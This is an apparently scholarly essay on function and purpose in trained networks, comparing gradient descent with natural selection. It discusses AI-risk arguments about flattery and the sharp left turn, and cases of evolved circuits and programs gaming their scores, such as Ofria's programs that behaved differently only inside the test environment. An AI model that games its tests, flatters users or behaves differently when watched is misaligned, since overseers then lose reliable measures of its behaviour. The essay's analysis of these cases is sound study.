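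Which approach to take depends on what one wants to predict. Whether a replica filled with acid will produce a current doesn't depend on what the makers believed. But knowing that the jars held scrolls would help an archaeologist predict what lies beside the next jar more than knowing that they would have made good batteries.

### History or present contribution

Some accounts of purpose do not require a designer. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's purpose is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Millikan and Karen Neander developed accounts in which that explanation involves selection. Pumping is a *selected effect* of hearts because pumping is why selection preserved hearts.

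Robert Cummins's account of function leaves out history. One chooses a capacity of a whole system and shows how the simpler capacities of its parts combine to produce it. A part's *causal role* is what it contributes to that capacity. The heart's role in circulation is to pump, but if the chosen capacity is a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, the heart's sound has a role too.

The selected-effect and causal-role accounts of function disagree about a heart too weak to pump. On the selected-effect account, the heart's function is still to pump, and it is failing to do so. The causal-role account considers only what the heart contributes, and since this one contributes no pumping, it can be said to fail only by comparison with a healthy heart.

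Millikan had a further reason to care about history. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance toward anything that behaves rationally, whatever produced the behavior. Millikan asked why rational behavior up to now should lead anyone to expect more of it. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could reasonably expect the hidden part to show the rest of Stockholm if somebody had drawn a map, but not if the marks came from spilled ink.

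Millikan thought that rational behavior that arose by accident would be like the spilled ink. A frog might conceivably aim its tongue correctly by accident, she thought, but rationality requires many different responses to many situations and is far too finely tuned to arise that way. An observer who sees enough rational behavior can infer that selection produced it, and can then expect it to continue. She concluded that the intentional stance depends on the design stance.

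### Two filters with the same weights

A failing disk could, by chance, fill a file with random numbers that match every weight of a trained spam filter. If the filter has 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in $2^{8000}$, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The filter would compute the same probability of spam for every message whether it used the random file or the original.

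Suppose the filter is the one that gave a brother's note about winter tires a 55 percent probability of being spam. An error then changes the weight for "university" from −3.3 to 3.3 in both files. The note's sum rises from 0.2 to 6.8 and its probability of being spam rises to 99.9 percent, so both copies send it to the junk folder.

On a selected-effect account, only the trained filter is malfunctioning. The weight that changed had been negative because a negative value reduced errors on the training messages. This assumes that training is a kind of selection, and Millikan does mention learning, alongside natural selection, as a process that selects. The same change has the same result in the chance copy, but it is not a malfunction there because none of the copy's weights was selected for its effects.

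A causal-role account treats the two files alike. In both, the weight once lowered the scores of messages that mention a university and now raises them. An engineer can call this a fault in either file if she chooses to compare that file with yesterday's version.

She may also want to know whether she can rely on a file for new messages. Suppose she finds a file of unknown origin that sorts twenty messages correctly. If the file is random and its answers are like coin tosses, it had about one chance in a million of doing this, and its chance of sorting the next message correctly is still one half. A trained filter that is right 95 percent of the time would have about a 36 percent chance of sorting all twenty correctly, and a 95 percent chance of sorting the next one correctly.

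Even if only one file in a thousand on her disk came from training, the odds that this one did are now about 375 to 1. By Millikan's argument, she can expect a correct answer to the twenty-first message because she can infer a history of training from the first twenty.

The argument stops applying once the engineer knows that the random file matches the trained one weight for weight. The two files must then give the same output for any new message, so she can expect from the random file whatever she expects from the trained one. The training history was evidence about the weights only until she knew they matched. Millikan made the stronger claim that rationality is never just a matter of a thing's present dispositions, but predicting what the two files will do gives no reason to accept it.

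### A vending machine moves to Panama

The chance copy could acquire a purpose if an engineer found it and installed it in a mail program. Dennett discussed a similar case, an American soft-drink machine. Its coin tester enters a state he called Q when someone inserts a quarter, and the machine then accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put the tester into Q. The tester counts as a quarter detector that makes mistakes, rather than a perfect detector of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

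Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as American quarters, and a standard vending machine accepted both. If someone ships the machine to Panama, it accepts the same coins as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and the American quarter is a slug.

Following Millikan, Dennett thought that whether the machine is correct to accept its first quarter-balboa, after ten years of accepting quarters, depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, accepting the first one is correct. If the machine arrived by mistake, accepting the first one means nothing, and the machine acquires its new purpose only when somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

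The move changes which acceptances the owner will regard as errors, and therefore what he will ask a mechanic to fix, but it doesn't change any prediction about which coins the machine will accept. Fodor thought the example irrelevant to the mind because he believed that artifacts have only the meaning people give them. Dennett applied the same rules to people. He believed that their thoughts get their meaning from what natural selection designed brains to do.

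### Giving a trained network a new job

The same thing can happen to a network. Suppose a librarian wants to collect mail about universities. She copies the original spam filter, with its weight of −3.3 for "university", and keeps every message with a spam probability below 50 percent. One message is a mass-mailed advertisement for a university degree. Its only words with nonzero weights are "money" and "university", so the sum is −2.5 and the spam probability is 8 percent.

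| Message | Probability | In the mail program | In the librarian's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's note about tires | 55% | Wrong: a real letter arrives with a warning | Right: she leaves it out |
| Advertisement for a degree | 8% | Wrong: spam reaches the inbox without a warning | Right: she keeps it |

The filter computes the same two numbers in both jobs, but it misclassified both messages when it was used to filter spam and classifies both correctly for the librarian.

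The librarian's purpose is still a poor basis for predicting what else the filter will do. For example, an announcement of a professor's lecture on campus may contain no weighted words. Its sum is then zero and its probability exactly 50 percent, so it stays out of the collection. Someone who knew only that the librarian uses the filter to find mail about universities would have expected the announcement to go in. A design-stance prediction assumes that the parts suit their purpose, but the librarian chose the filter as a whole, and nobody adjusted its weights to suit her task.

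Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a product must be redesigned to gain a new purpose, so they would say that the filter is still for catching spam. Dennett would accept the librarian's choice as enough to give it a new purpose. They would disagree less if she retrained the filter on examples of university mail, because retraining would be a redesign and could also make the weights suited to her purpose.

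A machine's design can also change without anyone deciding on a new purpose. Dennett discussed this in 1990, with reference to robots. When a robot does something ambiguous, its users can ask what it ought to have meant, then consult its designers. But the designers may have lost the blueprints, or the design may have shifted in response to the environment in ways they did not foresee and "can no longer decipher". He thought their opinions would still be valuable evidence, but that someone who studied the benefits and drawbacks of the robot's current environment might interpret the robot better than they could.

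A spam filter that keeps learning from its users could change in this way. Suppose people click the "spam" button on newsletters they once signed up for, because clicking is easier than unsubscribing. After a year, the engineer who built the filter to catch unsolicited mail would still expect it to deliver the newsletters, but someone who had watched what users clicked would expect it to send them to the junk folder.

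## Is gradient descent a designer in the sense that natural selection is one?

Gradient descent, not an engineer, set the weights of that filter, both before and after its users began clicking. Gradient descent is no more an agent than natural selection is. But a trained weight, like a heart, has a history in which its effects mattered. Whether that history can give the weight a purpose depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

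### One generation and one step

In a population of birds that mostly lay four eggs, mutation and sexual reproduction give individuals slightly different genes, so a few lay three or five. Nobody scores the birds, but those that lay four raise the most chicks. The chicks inherit their parents' genes, so genes for laying four eggs become more common, and the next generation starts from the new mixture.

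For gradient descent, take a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and an invented loss that is simple enough to work out by hand:

$$L = (a-3)^2 + 4(b+1)^2$$

The best weights are $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, where the loss is zero. Training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 9 + 4 = 13. The slope of the loss is $2(a-3) = -6$ for $a$ and $8(b+1) = 8$ for $b$, and these two slopes together are the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the update rule gives

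$$(a, b)_{\text{new}} = (0, 0) - 0.1 \times (-6,\ 8) = (0.6,\ -0.8)$$

The loss is now 5.76 + 0.16 = 5.92.

Gradient descent computed the direction of the change before the network with weights 0.6 and −0.8 existed, so no variant appeared first and then proved useful. It also doesn't check the result afterwards. With a step size of 0.4, it gives the weights (2.4, −3.2), where the loss is 19.72, and it would continue from this worse network.

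| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes differ between members of a population | One set of weights changes by a computed amount |
| What counts as success | Leaving more descendants, which nobody has to measure | A lower loss, which the procedure computes |
| What stays | Genes whose carriers reproduce more | Every change, even one that raised the loss |
| What passes on | Genes, from which each generation grows new bodies | The weights themselves |

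### Random mutations on the same slope

A much cruder procedure does nearly the same thing. It starts at (0, 0) again, adds a small random number to each weight, and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. One such mutation adds 0.01 to $a$ and leaves $b$ alone. Another subtracts 0.0028 from $a$ and 0.0096 from $b$. Each lowers the loss by about 0.06, and the two are equally likely if the random numbers follow a bell curve. Neither points the same way as the gradient step, but their average, (0.0036, −0.0048), is a smaller version of it. Every small mutation that the procedure keeps has a mirror image on the other side of the direction of steepest descent, so on average the sideways movements cancel and only the downhill movement remains.

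The second mutation moved $a$ away from its best value, but the procedure kept it because it also made a helpful change to $b$. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the change to $a$ but selection *for* the change to $b$. Gradient descent would not have moved $a$ the wrong way here, because it computes a separate slope for each weight.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the general result for networks of any architecture. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random change to a weight, the average movement per attempt, counting failed attempts as zero, is

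$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|}$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $|\nabla L|$ its length. In the example the length is 10. With $\sigma = 0.01$, an average attempt moves the weights 0.004 in the direction (0.6, −0.8), so it takes about 250 attempts to go as far as the single gradient step did. Because the formula divides by the length of the gradient, a steeper slope does not make progress faster, and the result is a variant that engineers call clipped gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues also studied a version that sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, with a probability that falls as the harm grows. Its average movement is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent.

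The match is between gradient descent and the average of many evolutionary runs from the same starting weights, and it is exact only as the mutations become vanishingly small. In one test, Whitelam's group trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 evolved networks was close to the network trained by gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. The test also worked for a deeper network with 7,489 weights. But when the procedure sometimes accepted harmful mutations, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, although their average still resembled it. A species has only one history, so a biologist can't use a proof about averages to determine which of the possible histories it took.

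Random mutation also becomes very inefficient in large networks. In a network with a million weights, a mutation moves the weights a total of about $1{,}000\sigma$, but the average downhill progress is still only $0.4\sigma$. Gradient descent computes all million slopes with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times, and its whole step goes downhill.

### Evolving a language model

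Because of that inefficiency, most engineers assumed that nobody could evolve a model with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried it anyway in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using a method called an evolution strategy. It makes randomly altered copies of a model and scores each copy on a task. It then adds up the alterations, counting those of the high-scoring copies positively and those of the low-scoring copies negatively, and moves the original model slightly in the resulting direction. No single copy survives, and the next model is a blend of all of them.

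The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy used only 30 copies per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. It raised one model with three billion weights from 10 percent correct to 60.5 percent. The best result from gradient-based reinforcement learning on the same model was 32.5 percent.

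In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies. All the model's numbers were integers, so its loss had no slope for gradient descent to follow. Genes are similar, since there is nothing halfway between two letters of DNA. The model's prediction error was slightly lower than that of a conventional network trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte of text against 3.58), but the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the evolutionary update converges to the gradient if the alterations shrink fast enough as the number of weights grows.

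To save memory, they built each alteration to a table of weights by multiplying one random column by one random row. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, that means storing 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of the method, gives a formula for how much these crude mutations add to the random error of the update. For a table of this size, the increase is only about 0.4 percent. The mutations can also bias the direction of the update, but the bias shrinks as the alterations get smaller.

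Evolution and gradient descent can reach similar accuracy while changing a model's weights very differently. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to each question, compares their rewards, and uses the gradient to make the better answers more likely. When they trained a model with four billion weights on each of four tasks separately, the two methods reached similar accuracy. On Countdown, for instance, 100 steps of evolution gave 75.1 percent and GRPO gave 74.5. When they trained the model on the four tasks in succession, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly unrelated direction.

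Most of this extra distance was a random walk. If a weight has no effect on the task, the scores carry no information about it, but the evolution strategy still adds a blend of random numbers to it at every step. Hoy's group derived a formula for how far such useless movement should carry the weights:

$$\text{distance}^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate (0.00075), $d$ the number of weights (about four billion), $T$ the number of steps (400 for all four tasks) and $N$ the number of copies (30). These values give a distance of about 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. The changes that made the model better at its tasks are too small a part of the total to be detectable in this figure.

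The same thing happens in genetic drift, when a gene with no effect on survival becomes common by chance. Drift can also do harm. Over the four tasks, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's rose slightly to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolved model improved and the GRPO model got worse. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that an evolved model gradually lost an earlier skill, though the study tracked only one such skill.

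### How much do the differences matter?

Natural selection works on populations, in which cuckoos that eject eggs compete with cuckoos that don't. A network trained by gradient descent has no rivals, and the gradient only compares it with slightly different networks that nobody builds. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can tell us about advanced AI, treats natural selection as a matter of degree and counts computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but often don't mutate, and a programmer wrote them. Gradient descent copies the network's weights faithfully from step to step, but without a population it would be a marginal case too, if it is one at all.

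Purposes don't necessarily need a population. The mutation procedure only ever has one network, and it keeps a change because the change lowered the loss, which is enough for a selected effect. A population adds variety. If food becomes scarce, some birds may already lay three eggs, whereas a single network has no alternative versions.

Gradient descent computes the direction of each change, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants to give weights a purpose. A selected effect requires earlier versions of the feature, but gradient descent changed $b$ to −0.8 before any network with that weight had run. After one step, $b$ is much like the first cuckoo chick to eject an egg. But as training continues, the slopes at (0.6, −0.8) are −4.8 and 1.6, so the next step moves the weights further the same way, to (1.08, −0.96). If −0.8 had been too low, the slope for $b$ would have had the opposite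 sign and the step would have moved $b$ back. By the end of training, a weight has usually been through thousands of such corrections, and its value depends on how nearby values affected the loss.

Training also has a written objective, and an engineer who edits the loss formula changes the next training step. Natural selection has no such formula. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not its target. Von Bülow's selection stance suits gradient descent at least as well as natural selection, because an engineer has written down the quality that training is meant to improve.

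People also choose the data and the architecture, so it makes sense to ask what they wanted from those choices, which is the intentional designer stance. An engineer can explain why the spam filter has one weight per word, but she never chose −3.3 for "university". Only the teleological design stance applies to the weights, as it does to a kidney. Gradient descent is a designer like natural selection in the limited sense that it produces parts that suit a task without representing why they suit it. Unlike natural selection, though, it works within a plan that people made.

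### Does a trained weight have a free-floating rationale?

The spam filter's training could explain a weight of −3.3. The slope of its loss with respect to a word's weight is zero when the word is missing from a message. If the word is present, the slope is $p$ for a legitimate message and $p - 1$ for spam, where $p$ is the filter's current estimate of the probability that the message is spam. With a step size of 0.1 and $p$ at 50 percent, a linguist's post containing "university" lowers that word's weight by 0.05, and a spam message containing it raises the weight by the same amount. Far more linguists' posts than spam messages contained the word, so its weight fell.

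Nobody had this reason in mind. The engineer wanted fewer errors and never thought about signatures. The procedure computed that a lower weight would reduce the loss, but it did not represent linguists or their habits. The reason still made a difference, because the weight would not have fallen so far if linguists had signed their posts without naming a university, and so it is a free-floating rationale in Dennett's sense. The general aim of catching spam is not one, since the engineer had it in mind from the start.

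She can also test the rationale more directly than a biologist usually can, since nobody can rerun the evolution of the cuckoo without competition for food. If she deletes the signatures from the training messages and retrains from the same initial weights, the weight should end up much closer to zero.

Some features of a trained network have no such rationale. If "phlox" never appears in the training messages, the slope for its weight is always zero. If that weight started at 0.4, it is still 0.4 at the end, and the only explanation is its random starting value. (Many engineers add a small penalty for large weights, which would gradually shrink it.) In an evolution strategy, the same weight would have drifted.

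A single weight can also be partly favored by training and partly left over from its starting value. Suppose the words "kind" and "regards" always occur together in training, so every step changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and training brings their sum down to −1, they end at −0.3 and −0.7. The loss explains the sum, but the gap of 0.4 is left over from the start. The gap affects the output only when a text contains one word without the other.

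The order of the examples can also affect the final weights. Suppose training alternates between two examples, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. Their combined loss is lowest at $w = 0$, but with a step size of 0.1, $w$ never settles there. After many rounds it is about 0.11 if the first example came last and about −0.11 if the second did. The sign depends only on which example came last, so looking for its purpose would be the mistake that Gould and Lewontin warned about.

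Dennett's slogan "competence without comprehension" seems to fit such networks well. In his 2019 essay "What Can We Do?", he described the AI of the time as parasitic on human intelligence, because it extracts patterns from whatever people have produced. The cuckoo was shaped by competition for food, which nobody intended, but a language model learns from texts that people wrote for their own reasons. The rationale for one of the model's weights may therefore be free-floating even though the pattern it picks up exists because an author had something in mind.

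### Can evolution help to forecast AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison as a warning. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building an AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. One of their premises is that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the role of humans in AI development is "that of natural selection" rather than that of an engineer.

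Their example is the squirrel, which hoards nuts without planning for winter or wanting descendants. Planning would require a brain that understood winter, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could evolve, so an instinct was easier to evolve. In the same way, they argue, gradient descent tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior in training, which may not be what the developers wanted. They suspect that some chatbots acquired a drive to flatter users because training often rewarded flattery. They also use human taste to show how a mechanism's effects can change later, since a liking for sugar that once led people to nutritious food now leads them to junk food.

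*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that natural selection has to fit all its results into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts each of a model's billions of weights directly. The paper argues that this difference makes friendly AI less likely. With a small genome, the simplest way to make an animal that looks like a good friend may be to make one that really cares about its friends. A large network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can imitate friendliness without really caring.

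Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputed an earlier use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping AI safe stop working. Its supporters pointed out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope replied that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. Evolution shapes a brain that learns for a lifetime, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies. At two updates per second, he estimated, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Developers don't train a network for billions of steps, delete it, and adjust its starting point slightly, so he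 saw no similar body of lost learning that AI could start using.

He also rejected the comparison between modern people and a trained network that meets unfamiliar inputs. People who grow up today learn from today's rewards, so he regarded ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs. He did not think they gave any reason to expect a single trained network to go wrong in new surroundings.

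His first argument seems right about the speed of human progress. The second depends on how much of a trait people learn. Yudkowsky and Soares say that genes connect the taste of sugar directly to the brain's reward system. Selection shaped those genes in one environment and they now operate in another, so the comparison still holds for this part of human behavior.

Pope concluded that forecasts of how fast AI will develop should not refer to evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this is "quite a leap". If understanding the mechanism behind a historical case made comparisons with it useless, forecasters would have to give up most of their other comparisons too. The objection is fair, but anyone who uses evolution as evidence still has to show which of its features carry over to training.

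Other critics accept the comparison but dispute what happened in evolution. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a great success in evolutionary terms. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we should expect to find traces of some, such as ruined cities built by elephants, and we haven't. Their absence is evidence against a quick disaster, but the success of a species doesn't show that its members want what selection favored, since squirrels also reproduce well without wanting descendants.

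*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares gradient descent to dog breeding rather than to natural selection. Breeders choose the conditions in which animals succeed, much as developers choose texts and rewards, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The paper adds that gradient descent corrects unwanted behavior more precisely than breeding can, because it adjusts each weight on each example, while a breeder must wait for a useful mutation. It also acknowledges that trained models sometimes generalize in strange ways that have no precedent in dogs or people, and that there is no substitute for studying gradient descent itself.

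The claim that training can favor a mechanism its developers did not intend doesn't depend on the examples of squirrels or dogs. The weight for "university" is one such mechanism, and the slopes explain how it arose. The larger claim, that a very capable system would end up with dangerous goals, doesn't follow from the slopes alone, because it also depends on which mechanisms gradient descent can reach most easily in a large network. The history of squirrels is weak evidence about that, because their genes had to pass through a bottleneck and a network's weights do not.

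## What happens when engineers read an evolved circuit or program as if they had designed it?

Evolved electronic circuits are easier to study than animals because an engineer can score every generation and then take the best circuit apart. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did both in 1996. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to wire part of a chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The finished circuit did this perfectly, so an engineer could have correctly predicted its output from its task, but predictions about its parts were much less reliable.

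### Two tones and no clock

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Each cell normally acts as a logic gate, applying a rule such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1" to inputs of 0 or 1. Thompson (1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*) used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set each cell's rule and its connections to its neighbors. There are $2^{1800}$ such strings, a number with 542 digits.

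The input was a wave that switched between a low and a high voltage at a frequency of either 1 kHz (1,000 times a second) or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or external timing components to measure the wave, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so it could cross 200,000 cells in the millisecond the slower wave takes to repeat. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the job.

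The algorithm started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, and calculated a score. Apart from two calibration constants, the score was

$$\left|\,\bar V_{1} - \bar V_{10}\,\right|$$

where $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_{10}$ are the average output voltages during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents that the algorithm picked by rank, usually with a mixture of two parents' bits and always with a chance of random changes, about 2.7 per string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took more than two weeks.

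The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100 it gave an almost steady 5 volts for the low tone, but by generation 2,800 it gave 0 volts for the low tone and 5 for the high one. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so this reversal did not lower the score. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

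### Cells that led nowhere

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output and removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next he used a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell, and otherwise it kept the cell's output constant. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary.

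Some of these 32 cells were missing from the diagram of paths to the circuit's output. None of the neighbors of one such cell took its output as an input, but the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that cell's output constant. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

An engineer who trusted the diagram would have deleted these cells as useless. The diagram shows the routes the chip's makers intended signals to take, much as the diagram of Millikan's clothes dryer shows how the dryer should operate. Physically, each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies voltages. It behaves like a logic gate only if the circuit follows certain design rules, such as giving the cell time to settle before its inputs change. Thompson did not score circuits on whether they followed those rules.

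He also explained why engineers can usually read each other's circuits. Nobody could design a circuit on paper by calculating every electrical interaction in it, so designers divide it into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and repeat this at higher levels. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) argues that designers using conventional methods therefore never consider most possible circuits. The design stance works well on human products partly because their designers had to make them understandable to themselves, a constraint that doesn't apply to a genetic algorithm.

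Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell kept probing the circuit and found that treating its cells as logic gates explained some of its behavior. That analysis implied that every feedback loop would settle within about 20 nanoseconds whenever the input was high, and measurements confirmed that the circuit became inactive. But within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling again, the circuit gave the correct output for how long the input had been high, which was 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other, so something in the chip had registered that duration while all the gates were inactive.

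They could not reproduce this in a digital simulation or with a copy made from separate chips. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and components to store a little charge.

Reading the circuit as logic gates still supported a prediction that the five-second tests could not. Every high period returns the loops to the same state, so small errors are unlikely to accumulate over months of use. Thompson and Layzell could rely on this without knowing where the circuit stored its record of time.

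### A light bulb and an open window

The circuit had evolved at about 31°C, plus or minus five degrees, and worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker briefly to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. The circuit could measure time only through the physical behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

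Thompson also loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip, with nominally identical cells. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm restored perfect performance. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. That description makes it sound more fragile than Thompson's measurements do.

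### An oscillator that became a radio

Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. He wanted it to run at 25 kHz using ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches, so a computer could connect them in any combination.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so at first there would have been nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. As Bird and Layzell report, the score for frequencies above 60 Hz was

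$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency over 20 samples, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of those samples, and $k$ a constant. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds. A 20 kHz signal that held steady for that long would earn 80 percent of the maximum reward for frequency, whatever its source.

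Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs at its input. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

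Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says that the circuit cheated. Layzell told the magazine that he had felt a mixture of respect and humor, as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. But the circuit broke no rule, since the formula rewarded a strong, steady signal and the circuit produced one. Layzell had guarded against a similar problem by giving no reward for frequency below 60 Hz, because the 50 Hz hum of the British electricity supply might otherwise have passed for an oscillation. He had not considered that the computers could cause trouble too.

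The real oscillators were not much easier to understand. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. Some of them stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but they worked without the iron if the computer set the circuit's switches again in the original order. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, which a small disturbance in the power supply could presumably upset.

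### Programs that passed the test

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robots. They chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often evolved programs behave as expected. They say the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

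In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. He had to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, scoring each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contains no numbers in the wrong order.

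In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. Suddenly many programs had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the files, and without them every program got a perfect score. Programs that had deleted nothing scored just as well, so the deletion gave its own program no advantage over them and is hard to call an adaptation for passing the test.

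Charles Ofria studied how self-copying programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. He expected copying speeds to stay level, and they did for a while, but then they rose.

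The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Evolution had produced programs that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. As with the cuckoo chick, the reason for stopping was free-floating, since no program had to represent the test as a test. Fast programs were simply deleted unless they happened to stop at the right moment.

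Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. Speeds still rose, because programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

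Reading the parts of an evolved program can also work. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of food, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to take a step too many. But one got a perfect score. When the researchers examined it, they found that it counted its steps and stopped after a fixed number. Once they knew what the counter was for, they could also predict that the organism would stop too soon on a longer trail, a failure that the score didn't reveal.

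### Which assumption was false?

A design-stance prediction can fail in different ways, and an engineer needs a different check for each.

| Assumption | Where it failed | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The parts do the jobs their makers gave them | Thompson's cells, which affected the output without a path to it | Disabling parts and measuring the effect |
| A high score means success at the intended task | The sorting program that returned an empty list | Checking the result in a way the score does not |
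| The engineer has listed everything the product can use | Layzell's radio, which needed computers nearby | Moving the product or changing its surroundings |

Thompson's circuit discriminated between the tones as intended, but trusting the diagram of its parts would have misled him. In the empty-list case, anyone who relied on the program's score would have believed that it could sort, though reading the code would have shown them at once what it did. Reinforcement learning agents sometimes follow an unintended rule for a similar reason.

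The radio belongs in two rows of the table because it had two causes. The formula rewarded signals that the circuit had not generated, and computers in the laboratory were producing some. The same formula might have been harmless in a room without computers, and the computers would have made no difference if the formula had measured where the signal came from.

Checks that disable parts of a circuit to see what changes can also miss parts that matter. When Thompson's program disabled cells in one corner of the circuit one at a time, each had too small an effect for the test to detect, but the damage was obvious after the program had disabled them all. He had to finish the search by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks also disable parts, and they can run into the same problem.

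### Changing the conditions during evolution

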